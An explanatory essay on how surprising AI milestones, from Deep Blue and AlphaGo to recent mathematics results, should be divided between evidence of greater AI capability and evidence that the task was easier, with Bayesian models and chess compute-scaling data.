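# How an AI Milestone Should Change Beliefs About AI Progress and About the Task

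## Why a surprising result has more than one explanation

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often name a task and a date, such as a machine beating the world chess champion or proving a certain theorem by a given year. When a machine succeeds well before the date, the forecast was wrong, but the early success alone does not show why. AI may have improved faster than the forecaster expected. Or the task may have required less ability than people supposed, in which case AI could be about as capable as they thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter chose only the second explanation for chess, concluding that the game required less thought than he had believed.

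In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that a program able to do so would have general intelligence and a person's temperament, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. His guess was about what chess requires, not when a machine would win, and it implies that a machine champion would be evidence of progress far beyond chess.

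In February 1996 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, won the opening game of a match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov went on to win the match, but the one game changed Hofstadter's mind about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in the New York Times article *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He said a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He called the game a watershed that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent.

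Before the match, Hofstadter believed both that chess needs general intelligence and that computers were nowhere near having it. After Deep Blue won, he could not keep both beliefs. He dropped the one about chess and left the one about computers unchanged, attributing the surprise entirely to the task rather than to AI progress. He had some evidence for this beyond the result itself. Deep Blue chose its moves mostly by brute-force calculation, and Davis points out that it could not answer a question as basic as "What is checkmate?", so it had beaten Kasparov without general intelligence. But Hofstadter's remarks do not allow for the possibility that computers had also come further than he had assumed, and that this might be a reason to expect more of them on other tasks. He still dismissed Deep Blue's chess with "so what?" in a later profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to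 Think*.

Others whom the Times interviewed drew different conclusions from the same game. Herbert Simon, an economics Nobel laureate who studied human thought, said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade, and he admitted that he had not understood how important brute force would be. He expected the event about thirty years too early, the opposite of Hofstadter's error. The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically "trivial" because both players see the whole position and every position has a best move.

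After Deep Blue won a rematch in 1997, attention moved to Go, a board game with far more possible continuations than chess. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* recounts that critics now described chess as relatively simple to crack and Go as the true test. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the Times that year, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." He added that it might take even longer, because a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. The Times reporter wrote that a computer victory at Go would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing."

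Google's program AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, nineteen years after Hut's prediction. The same reporter went back to Hut, who said, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." The follow-up article, syndicated in Deccan Herald as *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*, also withdraws the reporter's own claim. A win at Go, like a win at chess before it, no longer seemed to be much of a sign that AI was catching up with the human mind.

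### Milestones, capability and difficulty

A *milestone* is a task or test result that someone can describe in advance and that an AI system achieves for the first time. Winning a game against the world chess champion under tournament rules is a milestone, but "understanding chess" is not, because people would not agree on when it had happened. The *surprise* is the gap between what happened and what people had expected, in timing or probability. Hut's surprise was about eighty years. Hofstadter's can't be measured in years, because he had thought it improbable that a champion could do nothing except play chess.

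*Capability* means what AI systems can do in general, treated as a quantity that affects success on many tasks. This is a rough simplification, since Deep Blue was superb at chess but could do nothing else. *Task difficulty* is the capability a machine needs to do a task, which can differ from how hard people find it.

Recent evidence suggests that a task's difficulty for people often differs a good deal from its difficulty for AI models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks eighteen Vietnamese exams by the average mark of the human candidates and again by the marks of several AI models. Candidates did worst in the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, while Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, scored 10. The model's standing relative to candidates was lowest in the 2025 history exam, which candidates found much easier than the mathematics exam. The rank correlation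 between the human order and this model's order was 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the figure for one other model was 0.35.

The difficulty of a task for humans is still some guide to its difficulty for a model. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the accuracy of language models on French trivia fell from 0.60 on beginner questions to 0.48 on expert ones. On the topics the models knew least, however, their accuracy stayed close to random guessing at every level, while the accuracy of five French speakers declined gradually from beginner to expert. The paper suggests that a question's difficulty for a model may depend on how much the training text contains about the topic, which a person can't determine by introspection.

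Chess and Go players have a better instrument. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength that comes from game results: players who do better than their ratings predict gain points, and players who do worse lose them. If one player leads another by $d$ points, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a player has an expected score of one half against an equally rated opponent and 10/11 against an opponent rated 400 points lower. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the best chess program of July 2021 a rating of 3547, 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The program would score about 98 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his peak by this formula, though the figure is approximate because the top programs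 now earn their ratings against one another.

The formula depends only on the difference $d$. An unexpected win is therefore evidence that the gap between two players was not what people thought, but it doesn't show whose rating was wrong. The same is true of an AI milestone, with the AI's capability and the task's difficulty in place of the two ratings. In chess, Kasparov's rating was already known from his many games against other people, but most tasks have no such measure of difficulty.

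### Five explanations of an early success

Sometimes capability really has grown faster than people expected. In 2021 a doctoral student who later worked at OpenAI predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement in which the researcher recalled this prediction and reported that an OpenAI model had just solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Misjudging the MATH test cannot by itself explain that result, because the olympiad is a separate and much harder test. But mathematics as a whole might still suit machines better than the student had supposed.

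A task can also be easier for machines than its reputation suggests. Late in 2025, a system from Harmonic proved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for nearly thirty years. *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), an article in the Taiwanese magazine 科學人, reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, said the solution was relatively short and easy. A problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty when nobody knows how many people seriously tried to solve it.

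An organisation can also reach a milestone early by spending far more on hardware and staff than anyone expected, even if capability at a given cost has followed its expected path. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, with about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better. The better chips were ordinary progress that a forecaster in 1997 could have projected, but the number of processors depended on how much the developer chose to spend.

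Selection is harder to see from outside, because failures seldom make the news. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that he expected AI systems to sweep through thousands of conjectures, and that a few of those they solved might be high-profile. If a system has a 1% chance of solving each of a thousand open problems, it will solve about ten. The public will hear about the most famous one, even though the system's chance of solving any problem chosen in advance was only 1%.

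Finally, the test may not measure what people thought it measured. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of expert-level questions. The review found 16 questions whose official answers were incorrect or physically meaningless. A model that does the physics properly on those 16 loses marks it could have earned by giving the faulty answers. The review covered only a selection of text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may not hold for the whole exam.

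One event can fall under several of these explanations. Bloom also thought the solution to the Erdős problem might have been in the system's training data, in which case the problem tested recall more than reasoning. Deep Blue's win is also ambiguous. People who cared about chess itself learned that it was easier for machines than expected, while those who had treated chess as a test of general intelligence, as Hofstadter had in 1979, learned that it was a bad test.

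### What depends on the division

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, a forecaster might have reconsidered when AI would reach milestones in Go, machine translation and filling in tax returns. If Deep Blue won because AI was more capable than expected, all three dates should move closer, since all three depend on capability. If chess was merely easier for machines than people had believed, the chess forecast was wrong, but the other dates can stay nearly the same. They should still move a little, because someone who misjudged chess may have misjudged Go for the same reason.

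The other explanations call for narrower changes. If the result depended on unusual spending, the forecaster should expect earlier success only on tasks where somebody will spend as much. If a laboratory tried many tasks, the forecaster needs to know how many it failed. If the test was faulty, the forecaster needs a better one and can wait for its results before changing the forecasts.

The cautious reading of Deep Blue's 1997 win was right for a time. Brute-force search was not enough for Go, and anyone who had concluded from Deep Blue that machines would soon master everything else would have repeated Simon's mistake of 1957. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point about AlphaGo in the article that Deccan Herald carried. She wrote that the program could not generalise even to games that resembled Go but had different rules, which makes its skill at Go weak evidence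 about other tasks.

But a forecaster who attributes every surprise entirely to the task will make mistakes later. Each correction looks reasonable on its own, but the forecast for the next task never changes. By 2023 Hofstadter was listing the tasks that had fallen to AI: chess, then Go, then translation, then intelligible answers to difficult questions, and even writing poetry. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had once thought that hundreds of years would pass before anything came near the human mind. Now part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He counted Kasparov's defeat as an early item in that series, though in 1996 he had taken it as a fact about chess.

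The question arose again in the autumn of 2026, when AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement that De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote in *After Math*. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the Riemann proof may mean that AI is close to superintelligence, or the skill behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

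## A probability model for dividing the surprise

When AI succeeds at a task earlier than expected, a forecaster should raise their estimate of AI's capability, lower their estimate of the task's difficulty, or both. How much to change each estimate depends on how sure the forecaster was of it beforehand. Someone who measured the AI's capability carefully but only guessed at the task's difficulty should mostly revise the guess. A small probability model gives the size of each revision.

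### One task

Let $A$ be the AI's ability and $D$ the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale, and suppose the milestone happens exactly when $A \ge D$. The forecaster knows neither number. Assume that the forecaster's beliefs about each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$ for ability, and mean $\mu_D$ and variance $\sigma_D^2$ for difficulty. The standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_D$ are roughly how far off the forecaster expects each estimate to be. Assume also that $A$ and $D$ are independent before the event, so that learning one would not change the forecaster's beliefs about the other.

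The event depends only on the margin $A - D$. Its mean is $\mu_A - \mu_D$, and since the variances of independent quantities add, its standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_D^2}$$

Let $z = (\mu_A - \mu_D)/s$, the expected margin in units of its standard deviation. The probability of the milestone is $\Phi(z)$, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z$. When the milestone happens, the forecaster strikes out every combination of $A$ and $D$ with a negative margin. The mean margin among the remaining combinations is higher than the old mean by $\lambda s$, where

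$$\lambda = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the curve at $z$.

A larger margin can come from a higher $A$ or a lower $D$. Ability contributes $\sigma_A^2/s^2$ of the margin's variance and difficulty contributes the rest, and with normal distributions the increase splits in the same proportion:

$$\text{mean of } A \text{ rises by } \frac{\lambda\sigma_A^2}{s}, \qquad \text{mean of } D \text{ falls by } \frac{\lambda\sigma_D^2}{s}$$

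Suppose $\mu_A = 0$, $\mu_D = 2$, $\sigma_A = 0.5$ and $\sigma_D = 1$, in arbitrary units, so the forecaster thinks the task is well beyond current AI and is twice as unsure about the task as about the AI. With these values, $s$ is about 1.12, $z$ is about $-1.79$, and the milestone had a probability of about 3.7%. After it happens, the mean of $A$ rises by about 0.49 and the mean of $D$ falls by about 1.96. Four fifths of the surprise goes to the task, because a standard deviation twice as large means a variance four times as large.

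The improbability of the event does not affect these shares. If the forecaster had put the mean difficulty at 3, the milestone would have had a probability of about 0.4%, and seeing it happen would have led the forecaster to raise the estimate of $A$ by 0.67 and lower the estimate of $D$ by 2.67. Both revisions are larger, but the ratio is still one to four. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the size of the surprise that AI has leapt ahead, unless the forecaster was more uncertain about ability than about difficulty. The opposite mistake is just as easy. Hofstadter put all of Deep Blue's win down to chess, which in this model is correct only for someone who had no uncertainty about computers.

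Microsoft rates the players of its online games with nearly the same calculation, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe in *TrueSkill*. The system keeps a mean and a variance for each player. When a newcomer beats a veteran, the newcomer's rating rises a lot, while the veteran's hardly falls because it rests on many earlier games. The Elo system keeps only a single number for each player, and the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so every result splits the surprise evenly between them.

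*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers TrueSkill as a way of comparing AI models, gives the winner's gain as $\lambda\sigma^2/c$. Here $c$ corresponds to $s$, but it includes an extra variance for chance, since a player can do better or worse on the day than their skill would suggest. The same is true of an AI system. If luck in the attempt has a variance of 1 in the example above, the milestone had a probability of about 9%. Reaching it then raises $A$ by only 0.30 and lowers $D$ by only 1.20, and the forecaster attributes the rest of the surprise to luck. Running the system again helps to check this, because luck seldom repeats.

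### Explaining away

Ability and difficulty were independent before the event but are correlated after it. The forecaster has ruled out every combination in which the task was too hard for the machine, so difficulty can now be high only if ability is also high. In the example, the correlation between $A$ and $D$ rises from 0 to about 0.70. Later evidence about either one therefore changes the estimate of the other.

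Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) illustrates it with a farm. The weather has no connection with whether the farmer used a good fertiliser. But once we know that the crop was extremely good, learning that the weather was superb makes it less likely that the farmer used a good fertiliser, because the weather already accounts for the crop. For a milestone, the two possible causes are high ability and low difficulty, and confirming either one weakens the case for the other.

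Suppose someone now measures the AI's ability on unrelated tests and gets a reading of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.2. Combining this reading with the milestone puts the mean of $A$ at about 0.25 and the mean of $D$ at about $-0.16$. Compared with the forecaster's initial estimates, estimated ability has risen by a quarter of a unit and estimated difficulty has fallen by more than two, so the forecaster should attribute about nine tenths of the surprise to the task. A reading of 1.5 with the same standard error would have put the mean of $A$ at about 1.34 and the mean of $D$ at about 0.73. The result on unrelated tests therefore determines whether the forecaster should now think the task was easy or fairly hard.

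Evidence about the task changes beliefs about the AI in the same way. If experts study the task and put its difficulty at 1.5, again with a standard error of 0.2, the mean of $A$ goes up to about 1.45, three times the rise that the milestone alone justified. A forecaster deciding what to investigate after a surprise can therefore start with the AI or the task, whichever is easier to measure.

Wellman and Henrion (1993) point out in *Explaining 'explaining away'* that this effect can reverse, so that confirming one cause makes another more likely. A hidden third cause can produce the reversal. Druzdzel and Henrion construct an example with three possible causes in which confirming one of any two makes the other less likely, as long as we know whether the third is present. If the third is unknown and has even odds, learning that one of the other two is present makes the remaining one slightly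 more likely. For AI milestones, undisclosed spending could be a hidden cause of this kind. The reversal cannot occur in the model here, where ability, ease and normally distributed luck are added together. It could occur if spending helped only for particular combinations of ability and ease, such as a weak AI and an easy task.

### Many tasks at once

Most of the surprise from a single milestone is attributed to the task's difficulty. To find how many milestones it takes to shift the surprise to ability, suppose that $k$ tasks are solved at the same time, all with the same prior mean and variance for difficulty. Suppose also that the AI solved each one just as its ability reached the task's difficulty, so that $A = D$ for every task. This is a fair approximation when people keep trying new systems on a problem and solve it soon after it becomes possible.

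Each difficulty estimate then doubles as an estimate of ability. If the forecaster thought the task had difficulty 2, give or take 1, and ability has just reached it, then ability is also 2, give or take 1. The new mean of $A$ is an average of the old mean and the $k$ difficulty estimates, in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

$$\text{mean of } A = \frac{\mu_A/\sigma_A^2 + k\,\mu_D/\sigma_D^2}{1/\sigma_A^2 + k/\sigma_D^2} = \frac{2k}{4+k}$$

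One task gives 0.40, slightly less than the earlier 0.49, because the AI now has just enough ability to do the task. Ten tasks give 1.43 and a hundred give 1.92. With a hundred tasks, nearly all the surprise is attributed to ability. The forecaster may have overestimated the difficulty of some tasks, but a hundred independent mistakes are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

People seldom make independent mistakes about what machines find hard, though. They judge by how hard the tasks are for people, or by what the last generation of systems could not do, and if that method misleads them about one task it probably misleads them about others. A *shared error* is a mistake in the same direction about many tasks at once. To include it, write the difficulty of task $i$ as

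$$D_i = \mu_D + C + e_i$$

where $C$ is the same for every task and each $e_i$ belongs to one task only. Averaging over many tasks makes the $e_i$ cancel but leaves $C$ untouched. The average of $k$ difficulty estimates has an error variance of $\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_e^2/k$, which never falls below $\sigma_C^2$.

If half the variance of each task's difficulty is shared, ten tasks raise the mean of $A$ to only 0.625, and adding more tasks cannot raise it above 0.67.

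| Tasks that fall together | Mean of $A$, independent errors | Mean of $A$, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0.67 |

The forecaster began with a gap of 2 between ability and difficulty. With ten tasks and half the variance shared, higher ability accounts for 0.625 of that gap, the shared error for 1.25, and the separate errors on individual tasks for the remaining 0.125. The forecaster should mainly conclude that the whole class of tasks was easier than it looked.

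Decision theorists have the same problem with panels of experts who read the same reports. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only some smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling tends to be "remarkably low." Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, gives a formula for sources that are all equally accurate and all correlated with one another to the same degree $\rho$. Together, $N$ of them are worth

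$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent sources, and never more than $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten tasks are worth about 1.8 independent ones and a million are worth less than two. If only a tenth of the variance is shared, the ceiling is ten.

Ignoring the correlation makes estimates much less accurate. Kahn simulated up to ten forecasters and pooled their probabilities in several ways. A rule that treated the forecasters as independent did as well as any other when they were independent, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of forecasters grew. Someone who counts each new AI success as separate evidence for general capability is using that rule, and their estimate becomes less accurate with each success they add.

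Many successes therefore favour the capability explanation only if the difficulty estimates did not share a mistake. Success on a hundred problems from one competition may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent successes, because one community rated all the problems by one standard. Success on five tasks from unrelated fields may be stronger evidence, nearly equal to five independent successes, when different people had different reasons for expecting failure.

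*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a shared error in the forecasts of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. Its author had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on the standard test tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but they turned out to be about twenty times longer. On such easily checked tasks, an AI system can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. This explanation applies to the whole class of tasks, so further successes within the class add little new evidence.

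The author nonetheless treated part of the surprise as news about AI in general. He had not thought AI systems could do such work yet. This and other evidence led him to raise his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The model supports this kind of division, because even a large shared error leaves some of the surprise to be explained by AI ability. It cannot confirm his specific numbers, which he called unstable.

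### Tasks that did not fall

The forecaster also accounts for failures by striking out the combinations in which $A \ge D$ for every task that the AI seriously attempted and did not solve. An expected failure carries little information. If the AI fails at a task it had a 3.7% chance of solving, the mean of $A$ falls by only about 0.02. If it fails at a task it had a 50% chance of solving, and whose difficulty the forecaster knew to within about half a unit, the mean falls by about 0.28.

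Expected failures matter more when they accompany a success. Suppose that the AI attempts ten tasks like the one in the first example, with independent errors, and solves one. The mean of $A$ then rises to about 0.28, compared with 0.49 after the success alone, and the mean difficulty of the solved task falls to about $-0.13$. High ability would explain the success, but an AI with high ability would probably have solved other tasks too. For example, an AI with an ability of 1.5 would have had a 31% chance of solving each task, and only about a 4% chance of failing all nine others.

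When difficulty errors are shared, the nine failures are also evidence against a shared error, because if the forecaster had overestimated the difficulty of the whole class, the other tasks should have been easy too. The remaining explanation is that this one task was unusually easy. The forecaster can't use failures to distinguish high ability from a shared error, because both predict success across the class. Distinguishing them requires tasks outside the class or an independent measurement of ability.

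The Redwood post gives evidence of this kind. AI systems were finishing software projects that would take a person months, but they still showed poor judgment on work that was hard to check. The author thought their judgment was improving much more slowly than their other skills. These failures are more consistent with a misjudgment about one class of tasks than with a general leap in ability, and he listed them as a reason not to shorten his forecasts further.

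### Level and growth rate

So far $A$ has been the AI's ability at one moment. Forecasts of later milestones also need its rate of growth. The simplest version is a straight line,

$$A(t) = a + gt$$

where $a$ is the level at the start, $g$ is the growth per year and $t$ is the time in years.

Suppose a forecaster expected AI ability to start at 0 and grow by 1 unit a year, so that AI would solve a task of difficulty 4 in year 4. AI solves it in year 2 instead. Even if the difficulty estimate was exactly right, the forecaster has learned only that starting ability $a$ and yearly growth $g$ satisfy $a + 2g = 4$. Ability may have jumped by 2 units and then kept growing at the old rate, or it may have been growing twice as fast from the start, and any mixture of the two fits equally well. The forecaster had expected AI to solve a task of difficulty 8 in year 8. The new forecast is year 6 if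 there was a jump and year 4 if growth is faster.

The division again depends on what the forecaster was unsure about beforehand. If the level has a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$ and the growth rate one of $\sigma_g$, and the two are independent, then growth accounts for a share of

$$\frac{t^2\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_a^2 + t^2\sigma_g^2}$$

of the extra ability at time $t$. With $\sigma_a = 1$ and $\sigma_g = 0.25$ this comes to a fifth in year 2. The best estimates become $a = 1.6$ and $g = 1.2$, and the task of difficulty 8 moves to year 5.3. In year 8 the same formula would give growth four fifths of the credit, since an error in the growth rate adds up over time and an error in the starting level does not.

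A second, later milestone helps because two points determine a line, but errors in both difficulty estimates affect the slope. If those errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 each, and the milestones are two years apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.7 units a year, which is most of the growth rate the forecaster is trying to measure. Shared error does less harm here than it did before, because overrating both tasks by the same amount doesn't change the difference between their difficulties. A series of milestones can therefore give a good estimate of how fast AI is improving even when it gives a poor estimate of how capable AI is.

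A forecast can depend heavily on whether a surprise is treated as a jump or as a steeper slope. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revises a January 2026 forecast that the best AI system would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. If this was a jump, and horizons then went back to doubling about every seven months, their average pace since 2019, they would reach about 32 hours by the end of December. If they doubled every three and a half months, the pace that the Redwood post reports for 2025, they would reach about 87 hours. The revised forecast was over 100 hours.

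The measurement alone could not justify that revision. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and the bottom of that range was barely above the previous model's score. The author relied partly on other evidence, such as AI agents writing a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The Redwood post's author was similarly cautious. He did not update much on one pair of unexpectedly strong models, since some models will always land above the trend, but he changed his mind when the next releases beat his expectations again. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds that a single strong result might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers cannot sustain, which is another reason to wait for more data.

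Long series of results can do better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves on four measures of progress since 2023, judging each curve by how well it predicts data it was not fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

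*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that a change in the tests could instead explain the steeper line. Around 2024, test makers began to publish many more tests of mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. These newer tests also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so steady improvement in the models could look like an acceleration. METR's measure has a similar break where it switches from very short tasks to longer ones. The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive and does not dispute that the later models are better. Still, the agreement among the three measures that sped up is weaker evidence of a real acceleration, because all three may have the same flaw.

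### Where the model breaks

The most serious simplification is treating ability as one number. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) describe several alternatives used in testing people, including a list of separate skills that each question may or may not require. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tried four skills instead of one and predicted held-out test scores much better than a single scale did. By its estimates, AI models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge by the summer of 2026, but human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles.

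The two-variable model can absorb some of this. Write the ability that matters for a task as a general part plus a part specific to tasks of that kind, each with half the variance. The milestone in the first example still raises ability on that task by 0.49, but it raises general ability, the only part that carries over to unrelated tasks, by only about 0.24. For Deep Blue, whose skill was almost all specific, even that would have been too much. (Forecasters can estimate these proportions with item response theory, which infers ability and difficulty together from many test results.)

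Estimates of ability can also depend on how someone measures it. Testing usually assumes that a test taker's errors are random and independent. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because their answers change with the phrasing of the question, the settings and the surrounding text. Ten good results from one set-up may therefore share an error about ability, just as ten difficulty estimates may share an error about the tasks. An independent reading of ability, like the 0.2 in the earlier example, is less informative if it came from the same set-up as the milestone.

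The bell curve also matters, because it makes very large errors almost impossible, while people's estimates of difficulty are sometimes wildly wrong. Suppose that the forecaster in the first example allows a 5% chance that the difficulty estimate is little better than a guess, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. When the milestone happens, the probability that the estimate was that poor rises to about 27%, and the mean of $A$ rises by 0.39 instead of 0.49. With fat tails of this kind on difficulty, the shares are no longer fixed, and the task's share grows with the size of the surprise. Fat tails on ability would have the opposite effect, and a forecaster who thinks that a sudden breakthrough is possible should include them.

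Finally, the model's assumptions fail when forecasters are more likely to hear about successes than failures. A forecaster who hears about the one success in ten but not the nine failures will put the mean of $A$ at 0.49, when the full record supports 0.28.

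## Chess and the measurement of difficulty after the fact

Until a machine succeeds at a task, people can only estimate how hard the task is for machines. Once a program succeeds, they can measure the difficulty by running it on slower and slower hardware until it fails. This shows the least *computing power* (the number of operations a system uses) that the program needs. A better program may need less, so the figure is an upper limit on what the task requires, and it can keep falling for decades after the milestone. In a *retrospective test* like this, people run new software on old hardware, or give a newly solved task to older systems, to see what solving it required.

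Chess suits the method well. Programs have played full games since 1957, Elo ratings put them on roughly the same scale as people, and many old programs still run. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for such measurements in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He proposed fixing a level of play and measuring the computing power each program needs to reach it. He hoped to separate the progress due to better software, bigger computers, and software adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation matters because a program written for a fast machine may rely on methods that help only at that speed, so its advantage over an older program may shrink on a slow machine.

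### Why looking further ahead is expensive

A conventional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and gives each position it reaches a score. It then chooses the move that leads to the best position it can force against good replies. The possible continuations form a tree, which branches at every turn. Thompson and colleagues give a simplified example in which each player always has 10 possible moves. Looking four turns ahead then means examining $10^4$ positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining $10^6$. If each turn multiplies the positions by $b$, a program that can examine $N$ positions sees

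$$n = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

turns ahead. Each extra turn therefore costs $b$ times as much computing power as the one before.

Real programs skip most continuations, because they can often prove that a move is bad without examining every reply. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) cites an estimate that a chess program needs about six times the speed to search one turn deeper. She also describes a 1970s experiment in which versions of a program called Belle, identical except for how far they looked ahead, played one another. Each extra turn added about 200 Elo points for versions rated between 1400 and 2000, and less for stronger ones. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 260 points for every tenfold increase in speed, at least for programs rated between 1400 and 2000.

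### Sixty years of ratings

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relation in the history of computer chess, from a program of 1957 to the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. Over that period, programs improved by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in the ratings of 31 programs. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, when planning the hardware it would need to beat Kasparov. (The paper dates that victory to 1996 instead of 1997.)

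We can't conclude from the 88% that hardware produced nearly all of the gain and better software very little, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated. Computing power grew by about 0.14 of a tenfold step a year, and 37.6 divided by 0.14 is 269, so the two trends alone imply a figure close to 242. If better programs had produced half the gain, the result would have been much the same, because the programs were improving over the same years and the calculation includes their contribution in the figure for hardware.

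A stricter check is whether ratings rose more when computing power rose more. When Thompson and colleagues ran this check for chess, the gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and changes in computing power explained only 3% of the variation in rating changes. They note that the check assumes better hardware raises ratings immediately, whereas programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Thompson and colleagues instead base their case for cause and effect on engineers' experiments and on the large sums people paid for faster systems. They concede that this case is weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell.

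The Belle experiment is better evidence that extra computing power makes a given program stronger, but it does not show how much of sixty years of progress came from hardware. To measure that, someone has to change the hardware while keeping the software fixed, or the reverse.

### New software on old hardware

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke measured how the strength of Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, falls on slower computers. He started from its published rating of 3302 on a home computer of the mid-2000s, where it examined about 17.5 million positions a move. He then had the program play a copy of itself with half as much time, which is equivalent to a computer half as fast, and used the score to calculate the difference in Elo points. He halved the time twelve times in all, playing 100 games at each of the early steps and 1,000 at each of the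 later ones.

| Times halved | Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 3 | 2.2 million | 3240 |
| 6 | 273,000 | 3030 |
| 7 | 137,000 | 2977 |
| 8 | 68,000 | 2802 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 2439 |
| 12 | 4,300 | 1903 |

The program lost 14 points from the first halving and 335 from the last. A tenfold cut lost it only about 70 points at the top of the table but over 800 at the bottom, so no single figure, such as 242 points per tenfold increase, can describe this program.

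Kasparov's rating, which Hippke gives as 2860, falls between the rows for seven and eight halvings, at roughly 86,000 positions a move. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports a similar result from more than 110,000 games, in which Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions a move to beat Fruit, an older program used as the equivalent of a top human player. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the roughly three minutes that tournament rules allowed for a move. The gap is a factor of about 400,000, although the counts are not strictly comparable because programs do different amounts of work on each position.

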